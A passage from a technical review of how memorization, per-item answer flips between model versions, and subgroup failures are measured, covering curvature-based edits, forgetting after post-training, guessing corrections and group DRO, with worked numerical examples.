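$$|m_i| \le \frac{1}{L_{\max}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{curvature}_i^{\text{without}}\big] + c.$$

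The curvature is the sum of the input Hessian's eigenvalues at example $i$, averaged over models trained without that example. The constant $c$ is the same for every example, so the researchers expect memorization to rise linearly with curvature.

But an upper bound allows an example to have high curvature and a low memorization score. The bound may also rule nothing out, because a memorization score can't exceed 1 and the constant $c$ may be 1 or more. This constant includes terms for the stability of training, generalization error and model bias, and each term grows in proportion to the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the stability term alone reaches 1 unless removing one example changes the expected loss by less than $L_{\max}/50{,}000$.

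The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. Ravikumar and colleagues calculated curvature with 1,000 CIFAR-100 models and 100 ImageNet models that Feldman and Zhang had released. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorization score and plotted each bin's average score against its highest curvature. The points lay close to a straight line, but the fit was worse near the ends of the range, especially on ImageNet.

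This plot reduces 50,000 CIFAR-100 images to 50 points. Images within a bin can vary widely even when the trend across bins is clear, so a developer can't judge from the plot how far to trust the curvature of one image. The maximum is also a poor summary of a bin, because it tends to be higher when the bin contains more images.

### Copying in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting with noise and removing it in steps. Its loss on a training image measures how well it restores a noisy copy of that image. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether input curvature can show when such a model has started to copy its training images. The usual check, generating thousands of images and comparing them with the training set, is slow.

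They trained six models on sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images and two on photos of faces. The validation loss of the ImageNet models fell throughout training, even as most of them came to generate only copies. The average curvature on the training images rose along with copying, and the average on the validation images reached a minimum and then rose too. On the face photos, the two averages separated at about the time copying started to accelerate.

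The averages were more useful here than the individual scores. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the others. But once a model reproduced all of its training images, an image's curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it.

Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative gap between training and validation curvature gets too large. On ImageNet, however, this gap peaked when most of the models were already copying heavily, so waiting for the peak would mean stopping too late. They tested only two datasets. They also describe their theoretical bound on memorization as a plausibility argument because it depends on a long list of assumptions.

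They also removed the ten most copied images from two of the training sets and trained new models. The new models' loss curvature at the removed images roughly followed the difference in loss between the old and new models. Late in training, however, the difference kept growing while the curvature fell.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) study the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, averaged over many examples. They argue that a direction that is very sharp for one memorized example will be nearly flat in the average, because few other examples depend on it.

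A toy case shows how this works. Suppose there are 10,000 examples. Each has a curvature of 1 in a direction $s$ that they all share, and a curvature of 100 in a private direction $u_i$ that affects no other example. If all these directions are unit vectors at right angles, the Hessian for example $i$ is

$$H_i = s s^\top + 100\,u_i u_i^\top,$$

and the average is

$$\bar{H} = s s^\top + 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} u_i u_i^\top.$$

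| Direction | Curvature for one example that uses it | Curvature in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 |
| Private | 100 | 0.01 |

One example's loss curves 100 times as much along its private direction as along the shared one, while the average loss curves one hundredth as much. A step of 0.1 in one private direction raises that example's loss by 0.5 nats and the average by 0.00005. The same step in the shared direction raises every example's loss, and therefore the average, by 0.005.

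The effect of averaging on private directions is better described as dilution than as cancellation, though Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel in the average". Their method approximates curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which averages terms of the form $\nabla\nabla^\top$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient for one example and one possible output. Each term contributes $(b\cdot\nabla)^2$ in direction $b$, which is never negative, so the terms can't cancel. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) gives the same account as the toy case, in which private directions are largely at right angles and averaging shrinks the curvature in each to about $1/N$ of its size.

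The curvature in a private direction falls as the dataset grows. In the toy case, it drops below the shared curvature once there are more than 100 examples. It never reaches zero, and ten copies of the same memorized passage would make it ten times as large.

### Removing low-curvature directions with K-FAC

If memorization depends mostly on directions in which the average loss is flat, deleting those directions should reduce memorization without much damage to anything else. But those directions are hard to find because the Hessian is so large. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, so its Hessian has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries.

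K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces this with two much smaller matrices. Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-2 7B, a smaller version of OLMo 2 32B. For each weight matrix, they recorded the activations $a$ (the numbers that enter the matrix) and the gradients $g$ of the loss with respect to the numbers that come out. They then averaged the products of each with itself:

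$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

The Hessian approximation combines $G$ and $A$, which have 16 million and 100 million entries in this example. It averages activations and gradients separately, so it loses information about which activations occurred with which gradients.

Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$, paired with an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$, gives one direction in the weights. The curvature in that direction is the product of their eigenvalues, $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The weight matrix is a sum over all the pairs,

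$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

The edit ranks the pairs by curvature, keeps them from the highest down until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. Suppose the eigenvalues of $G$ are 4 and 1, and those of $A$ are 5 and 1. The four pairs have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. Keeping 60% of the total requires only the first pair, and keeping 80% requires the first two.

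For OLMo-2 7B, they kept 60% of the curvature in two weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The calculation doesn't need a list of memorized passages, but they used one to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

### Recitation, reasoning and perplexity

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages. Given the first 64 tokens of each, the model could reproduce the next 48 exactly. They tuned the edit on half of the passages, then tested it on the other half and, separately, on famous historical quotations that were not used in tuning. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which takes examples of the text the model should forget and searches for individual weights to remove.

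| Measurement | Unedited | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Exact recitation, quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
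| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

The K-FAC edit stopped nearly all exact recitation, and it worked much better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations. But recitation was measured with the standard exact-match test, which misses near-verbatim copies and passages the model could still produce by sampling. When Merullo and colleagues accepted continuations at least 75% the same as the original, the rate on training passages was 8.8%. They don't claim the memories are gone, and say further training could bring them back.

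A simpler edit did almost as well on this model. It splits each weight matrix into components with singular value decomposition, which requires no data, and removes the smallest ones. Recitation fell to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49. The curvature-based edit, K-FAC, had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. Both edits cut the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and only to 67.8% with the simpler edit.

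The K-FAC edit's effect on other abilities varied greatly. OLMo-2 7B kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning tasks, 93% to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74% to 86% on factual questions without it, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic.

Perplexity rose by 20%, or 0.18 nats per token, which shows that the edit did some damage but not where. The K-FAC edit had the lower perplexity of the two but lost far more on GSM8K, so ranking the two methods by perplexity gives the wrong order for arithmetic. Arithmetic makes up a small part of ordinary text, so even a large increase in loss on those tokens has little effect on the average.

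An average over benchmark tasks can also hide the damage. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the average score fell by only 2.4 percentage points, from 49.9% to 47.5%. But the score fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects and from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic.

### Whether the model memorizes arithmetic

In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and reached the correct expression, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. The activations for arithmetic problems also used the low-curvature directions relatively heavily, as did the activations for memorized passages. These results are consistent with the model having memorized its sums, but they don't prove it.

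However, low average curvature doesn't distinguish memorization from a general skill that few examples need. In the toy case, suppose 100 of the 10,000 examples require carrying a digit, and each has a curvature of 1 in a direction used for carrying. The average curvature in that direction is 100 × 1 / 10,000, or 0.01, the same as for a private direction. An edit based on average curvature would treat both directions the same way, even if the model could use the carrying direction for sums it had never seen.

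Merullo and colleagues leave the question open, suggesting that a model of this size may have memorized arithmetic problems or that precise calculation may depend on narrow, specialized directions. One could investigate this by comparing how much the edit reduces performance on sums that are common in the training text and on sums that never appear there. If the model calculates them all in the same way, the edit should affect both about equally.

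The results on facts fit the dilution account. The edit barely changed accuracy on relations that appear often in text, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78%. The model memorizes both kinds of fact in the ordinary sense, so how often it uses a fact also seems to matter.

### The choice of layer and data

Bernstein and colleagues tested the same idea on small networks, where they could calculate the Fisher matrix for each layer without K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set, so a network could learn those labels only by memorizing them. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was about 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image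 rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff separated them.

The separation also depended on which images were used to calculate curvature. In one of the later layers of a network trained with 10% wrong labels, the separation was clear when the sample contained only correctly labelled images and weaker when the sample also included mislabelled ones. A direction's average curvature depends on how many examples in the sample use it, so a sample with more memorized examples gives their directions more weight.

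Likewise, if Merullo and colleagues had calculated OLMo-2 7B's curvature from text with more arithmetic, the directions used for arithmetic would have had a higher average curvature, and the edit would probably have kept more of them. A developer who wants to preserve a rare skill could therefore try adding examples of it to that text.

### Losses at nearby weights

The per-sample local learning coefficient is an exploratory measure of how easily changes to the weights raise each example's loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different settings of the weights give the same outputs. The method repeatedly adds noise to the weights while pulling them back towards their trained values, and records every example's loss at each step. An example's score is based on how far its average loss during this process exceeds its original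 loss.

This can detect a loss that stays flat for a short distance and then rises steeply, which the Hessian would miss because it describes the loss only very close to the trained weights. In small tests, mislabelled digits had higher scores than correctly labelled ones. But the scores depend on settings such as the amount of noise, and it isn't yet clear how to choose these for a large model.

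## Comparing two versions of a model item by item

The K-FAC edit damaged a model's arithmetic and left its logical reasoning mostly intact. More routine changes, such as fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, can also correct some of its answers while making others wrong. Researchers call the questions whose answers change in either direction flips. A change in accuracy shows only the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost.

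### The four outcomes

Suppose a developer tests both versions on the same 1,000 questions.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the change** | 640 | 60 |
| **Wrong before the change** | 70 | 230 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 71%. It would rise by the same amount if the new version gained ten answers and lost none. If $L$ is the share of questions lost and $G$ is the share gained, then

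$$a_{\text{post}} - a_{\text{pre}} = G - L.$$

Given only the two accuracies, $L$ could be anything from 0 to 29% here, because the new version gets 29% of the questions wrong and the old one could have got all of those right.

Some studies instead report retention, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 640 out of 700, or 91.4%. The 60 lost answers are 6% of all the questions but 8.6% of those the old version got right.

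### Updated and compressed models

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied negative flips, which are examples that an old image classifier got right and its new version gets wrong. They write that reducing inconsistency between versions can matter as much in practice as reducing the error rate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that ordinary training doesn't prevent negative flips because it lowers the error over all examples without constraining the result on any particular one. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, trains the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. This reduced negative flips, and using an ensemble of networks as the reference model reduced them further without affecting the new model's accuracy.

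Pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its weights. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compared a population of pruned networks with a population of unpruned ones and flagged each image for which the two populations' most common predictions differed. Using populations reduces the influence of any one training run, and the method doesn't need correct labels. But the most common prediction is a coarse measure. In a two-class problem, the method flags an image if the share of networks predicting "cat" falls from 51% to 49%, but not if it falls from 95% to 55%.

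Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that a quantized language model loses about as many correct answers as it gains, so accuracy stays about the same even though users may get noticeably different output. A likely reason is that small changes in the weights mostly flip questions where the model's top two answers were almost equally probable, and the original model gets about as many of these right as wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites evidence that fits this explanation. With 4-bit weights, models' confidence fell disproportionately on examples where the original model's confidence was already low. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) aims to reduce lost answers by preserving the margin, which is the gap between the most probable answer and the next.

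"Accuracy is Not All You Need" recommends reporting flips and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities $q$ are from the old probabilities $p$:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Another such measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Either measure can be large on a question that doesn't flip and small on one that does, as in these two made-up cases with two options each.

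| Old probabilities | New probabilities | Does the answer change? | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.20 | No | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Over many questions the relationship is much closer. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers nine families of compression methods, reports that the share of answers that change is about equal to total variation. To see why this is plausible, suppose that the probability of the first option falls by 0.03 on every two-option question. Total variation is then 0.03, and an answer changes only if the old probability was between 0.50 and 0.53. If the old probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 3% of the answers change.

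Neither measure shows whether the answers got better or worse, so a developer still needs the correct answers to separate losses from gains.

### Forgetting by training stage

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted flips in nearly 30 pairs of language models. Each pair is a model before and after a stage of post-training, the further training that follows initial training on a large body of text. They call lost answers forgetting and gained answers backward transfer. They argue for counting the two separately because knowledge isn't interchangeable, so learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

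The preprint by Harmon and colleagues (2025) used 12 public benchmarks, and the 2026 version added six sets of mathematics problems that aren't multiple-choice. They divided the benchmarks into about 100 parts and ran each test with at least three random seeds. The table gives the range of the models' overall results at each stage, corrected for guessing.

| Training stage | Answers lost | Answers gained |
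|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training, starting from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training on little data, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training on much data, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

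Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate if it is from 10% to 20%, and high if it is above 20%. Most of the results are low or moderate by this standard, and the researchers conclude that common training methods cause much less forgetting than earlier research had suggested.

Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused losses in every category and brought few gains outside the specialty. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, often produced losses and gains of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8% of answers and gained 11.4%, so the average alone would have shown almost no change.

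Reasoning training from a base model brought large gains in mathematics. QwQ-32B gained 54.8% of the free-form mathematics problems and lost 1.1%. In the "culture" category, it lost 15.7% and gained 2.9%. That category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Reasoning training on a small amount of data changed little except in mathematics when it started from an instruction-tuned model. With more data the results varied widely, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained them. Models trained on a mixture of subjects tended to lose less than those trained only on mathematics or code. There was no clear difference between using reinforcement learning and training the model to imitate worked solutions.

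Larger models usually lost fewer answers. In the s1.1 family, which developers trained on a small set of reasoning examples, the share of answers lost fell from 7.7% with 7 billion parameters to 3.9% with 32 billion. Models given further pretraining on code didn't show a steady decline, losing 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest. Harmon and colleagues also found that averaging the weights of models from before and after training didn't reliably prevent forgetting.

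A model can get an item wrong that it used to get right without having lost the knowledge. Some coding models put the right answer inside a program, where the grading software missed it, and others answered with a number when the test required a letter. The model with the 21.4% loss, Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Using another language model to find the answers made this model less of an outlier but left the overall trends unchanged. Forgetting after further pretraining also looked much larger when Harmon and colleagues tested base models with chat-style instructions instead of worked examples.

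### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can lose an answer it never knew. Suppose it knows the answers to a share $t$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. It gets $(1-t)/k$ of the questions right by luck and $(1-t)(k-1)/k$ wrong. The wrong share is also $1-a$, where $a$ is accuracy, so the lucky share is

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers lost by chance by multiplying the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards:

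$$L_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

They subtract this from the raw loss and replace any negative result with zero. Their formula for answers gained by chance gives the same number, so the correction lowers the loss and the gain equally and doesn't affect the net change unless a negative result is replaced with zero.

The preprint illustrates this with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. The lucky share before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying by the error rate after training, 0.30, gives a chance loss of 2%, so corrected forgetting should be 8%. The preprint gives it as "about 6%", and the 2026 version repeats the error. This mistake in the illustration doesn't show that the results in the tables are wrong.

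A more serious problem is that the formula assumes questions the model guessed correctly before training are no more likely than others to be wrong afterwards. But a model that has to guess on a hard question before training will often still have to guess afterwards.

If a model with 80% accuracy on the four-option test guesses as assumed, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. When it is run twice with no training in between, each guess has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of being right the first time and wrong the second, so 5% of all answers go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%. The other 3.7% looks like forgetting, and an equal share looks like backward transfer, although the model hasn't changed. In general, for an unchanged model, the formula removes only a share $1-t$ of the chance losses, so it is exact only if the model guesses on every question.

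Real models probably guess less randomly than this. A model that picks the same wrong option every time doesn't produce chance flips. Harmon and colleagues think training left one model, INTELLECT-2, largely unchanged. After correction, it had lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. They estimate that before training it could answer about 79% of the questions without guessing. With four options and fully random guessing, an unchanged model with that starting point would show about 3% forgetting after correction. The comparison is rough because their benchmarks have different numbers of options.

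Lucky guesses can also hide forgetting. Under the same assumptions, if accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing falls from 73.3% to 60%. This drop of 13.3 percentage points is larger than the 10-point drop in accuracy because the model still guesses a quarter of the forgotten answers correctly.

As a check, Harmon and colleagues also counted losses only on questions where two runs agreed before training and two agreed afterwards. In the unchanged model above, this would lower apparent forgetting from 5% to about 1%. Across the parts of the benchmarks, this measure correlated highly with the corrected one. The correlation supports their conclusions about where forgetting is greatest, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate.

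### Small net changes and untested abilities

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 256 medical questions and tested it on four benchmarks of other skills, with 512 questions each. Losses and gains almost exactly cancelled. Averaged over two training runs, about 73 of the 2,048 answers (3.56%) changed from right to wrong and about 74 (3.61%) changed from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

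Accuracy can also fall much more slowly than retention. In another experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on a different task at several learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. At the lowest rate, average accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by 0.1 points and retention was 97.0%. At 30 times that rate, accuracy fell by 3.0 points and retention was 82.2%. The model had lost more than one in six of its original right answers, but gains on other questions offset most of those losses.

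A count of flips covers only the questions in the test. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of abilities in seven language models after training on legal or medical data. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 0.4% higher than the original model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, but 16.4% lower on robustness across languages. These are changes in average scores, so they don't show how many individual answers flipped. Even a complete list of flips on MMLU-Pro would not have revealed the multilingual loss.

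Thede and colleagues also track changes in behavior, such as answer length. The same model's verbosity score fell by 4.3%. They point out that not every such change is harmful, and a user who wants short answers might prefer the new version.

### Flips in an unchanged model

To decide whether a loss of 3.56% is large, a developer needs to know how many answers would flip between two runs of the same model. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, a model always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 70% on every run, but from one run to the next it will lose about 50 correct answers and gain about 50, or 5% of the questions each way.

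Running the old version twice measures this baseline directly, without any assumptions about guessing. The developer should use the same prompts, sampling settings and grading method as in the comparison between versions. Running the new version twice also helps, because training can make a model's answers more or less consistent.

Let $D$ be the share of questions on which two runs disagree about whether the model is right, counting both losses and gains. If the old version gets question $i$ right with probability $q_i$, the new version does so with probability $q_i'$, and the runs are independent, then on average

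$$D_{\text{old, new}} - \frac{D_{\text{old, old}} + D_{\text{new, new}}}{2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i' - q_i)^2.$$

For example, suppose the two versions disagree on 12% of the questions, two runs of the old version disagree on 10%, and two runs of the new version disagree on 9%. The excess is 2.5%. It could mean that 2.5% of the questions changed from always right to always wrong or the reverse. It could also mean that the probability of a right answer changed by 0.16 on every question. The excess is an average, so the developer needs many runs per question to tell these cases apart.

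Always choosing the most probable token avoids sampling noise. An unchanged model should then give the same answers each time, so any flip is a real difference between the two versions on that exact prompt. But if the competing answers were almost equally probable, a slightly different wording of the prompt might have produced the opposite flip.

### Flips between training runs

Repeating a test on a finished model doesn't measure the randomness in training. In the BERT experiments described earlier, Zhong and colleagues found that changing only the fine-tuning seed altered 7.2% of the smallest model's predictions and 8.6% of the largest model's. With different pretraining seeds, about 10% to 11% of the predictions differed. Overall accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

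If two equally accurate runs differ on about 8% of items, each gets about 4% of all items wrong that the other gets right. The large BERT got a similar share, 4.5%, wrong that one run of the base version got right, so this single comparison is very weak evidence that the larger model is worse on any item.

The stronger evidence comes from many training runs and the baseline of mixed groups described earlier. Subtracting that baseline gives a valid lower bound on the number of items on which the larger model is worse. If the larger model is at least as good on an item, a large fall is at least as likely to appear by chance in the mixed groups as in the real comparison. On average, the subtraction therefore removes at least as many false alarms as the real comparison contains.

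The bound gets tighter with more pretraining seeds:

| Pretraining seeds per size | Items on which large is worse than mini | Items on which large is worse than base |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 1.9% | at least 0.4% |
| 6 | at least 3.1% | at least 0.9% |
| 10 | at least 4.0% | at least 1.2% |

This reasoning holds only if the runs are independent. Treating all 50 fine-tuned models of each size as independent gave a bound of 6% for the comparison with BERT-Mini. But each group of five shared a pretrained model, so Zhong and colleagues combined the predictions within each group, which lowered the bound to the 4.0% in the table. The evidence is clearest for the 0.91% of items on which the share of correct runs fell by at least 90 percentage points, because the mixed groups would almost never produce a fall that large.

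A flip caused by the training seed still affects users, because they get only one of the possible models. That model may have lost an answer that another training run might have kept. But the developer shouldn't attribute the flip to the model's size or the new training data, and changing either may not fix it.

Some examples are more likely to flip than others. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found that the split between forgettable and unforgettable training examples carries over from one network design to another. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) tested how well such patterns carry over when developers fine-tune image classifiers. They used retinal scans and photographs of birds and estimated how quickly each network forgot each image after learning it.

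The rank correlation between runs of the same network was 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, it was 0.45 for one network design and 0.59 for the other, but only 0.30 between the two designs. One run is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which images another run will forget, and less useful if the developer also changes the network design.

### Selecting the largest changes

A developer looking for damage will naturally start with the questions whose results fell the most, and some of those drops will be due to chance. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, each of which both versions get right half the time, and the developer runs each version five times. The chance that the old version gets a given question right all five times and the new version gets it wrong all five times is (1/32)², or 1 in 1,024. About ten questions will appear to have gone from 100% to 0% even though the two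 versions are equally good at them.

Fresh runs on those ten questions would give about 50% for both versions. The developer should therefore use one set of runs to choose the questions and another to measure the change. Reusing the first set exaggerates the drop even on questions that really got worse, because questions were more likely to be chosen if chance made their drop look larger. A threshold that allows for the number of questions tested, as described earlier, reduces false alarms but doesn't remove this exaggeration.

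Another check is to retrain the model and see whether the same questions get worse. The two lists will overlap somewhat by chance. Daga and Ramu measure overlap as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two unrelated lists that each contain a share $s$ of the items, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{s}{2-s}.$$

The overlap expected by chance is 5.3% if each list contains a tenth of the items and 33% if each contains half. An overlap of a third would therefore be strong evidence of a repeatable effect for the shorter lists but no evidence for the longer ones.

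### When the net change is enough

If the questions are interchangeable, only the net change matters. Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 randomly generated sums, and users will ask it about other sums of the same kind. Nobody needs the answer to a particular sum in the test. A new version gets 73 sums wrong that the old one got right, and 74 right that the old one got wrong. The two versions are about equally useful, provided that losing a correct answer is as bad as gaining one is good.

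Facts are less interchangeable, as Harmon and colleagues argue, but the net change is still useful. A question about one president is also a sample of the questions that users might ask. When the developer can't predict what a new user will ask, the net change estimates how much more or less often the model will answer correctly.

The lost answers matter more to people who already depend on the old version. Harmon and colleagues give the example of legal and medical work, where a professional may rely on a model's established behavior for certain kinds of question. If a law firm has checked the old version on 200 questions it asks regularly, it should check the new version on the same 200, because gains on other people's questions won't help the firm.

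A developer can account for this by giving lost answers a weight $w$, so that the value of an update is $G - wL$. With equal weights, the medical fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B had a value of 0.05 percentage points on the four other benchmarks. If a lost answer counts twice as much as a gained one, its value was −3.51 points (3.61 − 2 × 3.56). But the developer should first estimate how many of the flips would have happened without any change to the model, because a question that the model answers correctly half the time both before and after the update can flip without the user losing anything.

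## Failures confined to a subgroup, a few tokens or rare inputs

Comparing two versions of a model shows where the newer one has got worse. A developer with only one version may still want to know where it fails, and a good average loss doesn't show that. The failures might be confined to one kind of patient, to the few words in a long document that depend on something much earlier, or to one query in a million.

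### Subgroups without labels

An untreated pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be life-threatening. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a network that detects pneumothorax in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network's AUC for separating X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance.

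A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. When he labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The researchers report that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains. If all three AUCs used the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, and an overall AUC of 0.87 would mean that closer to 60% had drains. Either way, most of the pneumothorax cases had drains, which raised the overall AUC.

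Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled subgroups and the model does badly on some of them. Another network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 fractures in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures. The 90.0% depends on about four missed fractures, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points.

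They also produced the effect deliberately with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 larger groups of five. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Dolphins are a fifth of that group, so their 14-point drop accounts for 2.8 of the 4 points.

Hidden stratification isn't inevitable. A chest X-ray network trained to detect up to 124 findings detected pneumothorax about as well in each subgroup tested as it did overall.

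### Worst-group loss and group DRO

If a developer knows the groups, the simplest remedy is to report the average loss for each one and look at the highest:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L_i,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. This is less sensitive to wrong labels than a tail average, because a few mislabelled examples have little effect on the average for a large group.

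Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains a model to minimize the worst-group loss instead of the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, the model must tell blond hair from dark, and very few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the model must judge how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" usually go with contradictions.

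| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group in the training data | 56 of 4,795 | 1,387 of 162,770 | 1,521 of 206,175 |
| Ordinary training, average accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO with early stopping, average accuracy | 93.2% | 91.8% | 81.4% |
| Group DRO with early stopping, worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

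Group DRO alone made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has almost nothing to reduce. The high error on the worst group appears only on new examples. Stopping training early keeps the network from fitting every example, which creates a tradeoff between groups, and group DRO then favors the worst one. Early stopping without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds to 6.7%.

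The improvements lowered average accuracy by between 1 and 4 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have rejected all three models. Large gains in a small group also barely raise the average. The smallest group in CelebA makes up 0.85% of the data, so a gain of 47 points in that group adds only 0.4 points to the average.

Group DRO's main limitation is that it needs a group label for every training example. Later methods need fewer labels, for example by giving extra weight to examples that are difficult for the model. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the readily available information about medical images doesn't always correspond to the failures that matter to patients. A hospital may record a patient's age and sex but not whether the image shows a drain.

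### Searching for slices

Without group labels, a developer could start by reading the examples with the highest losses. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, did this for a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Nearly all the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled, such as a negative CD review with a four- or five-star rating.

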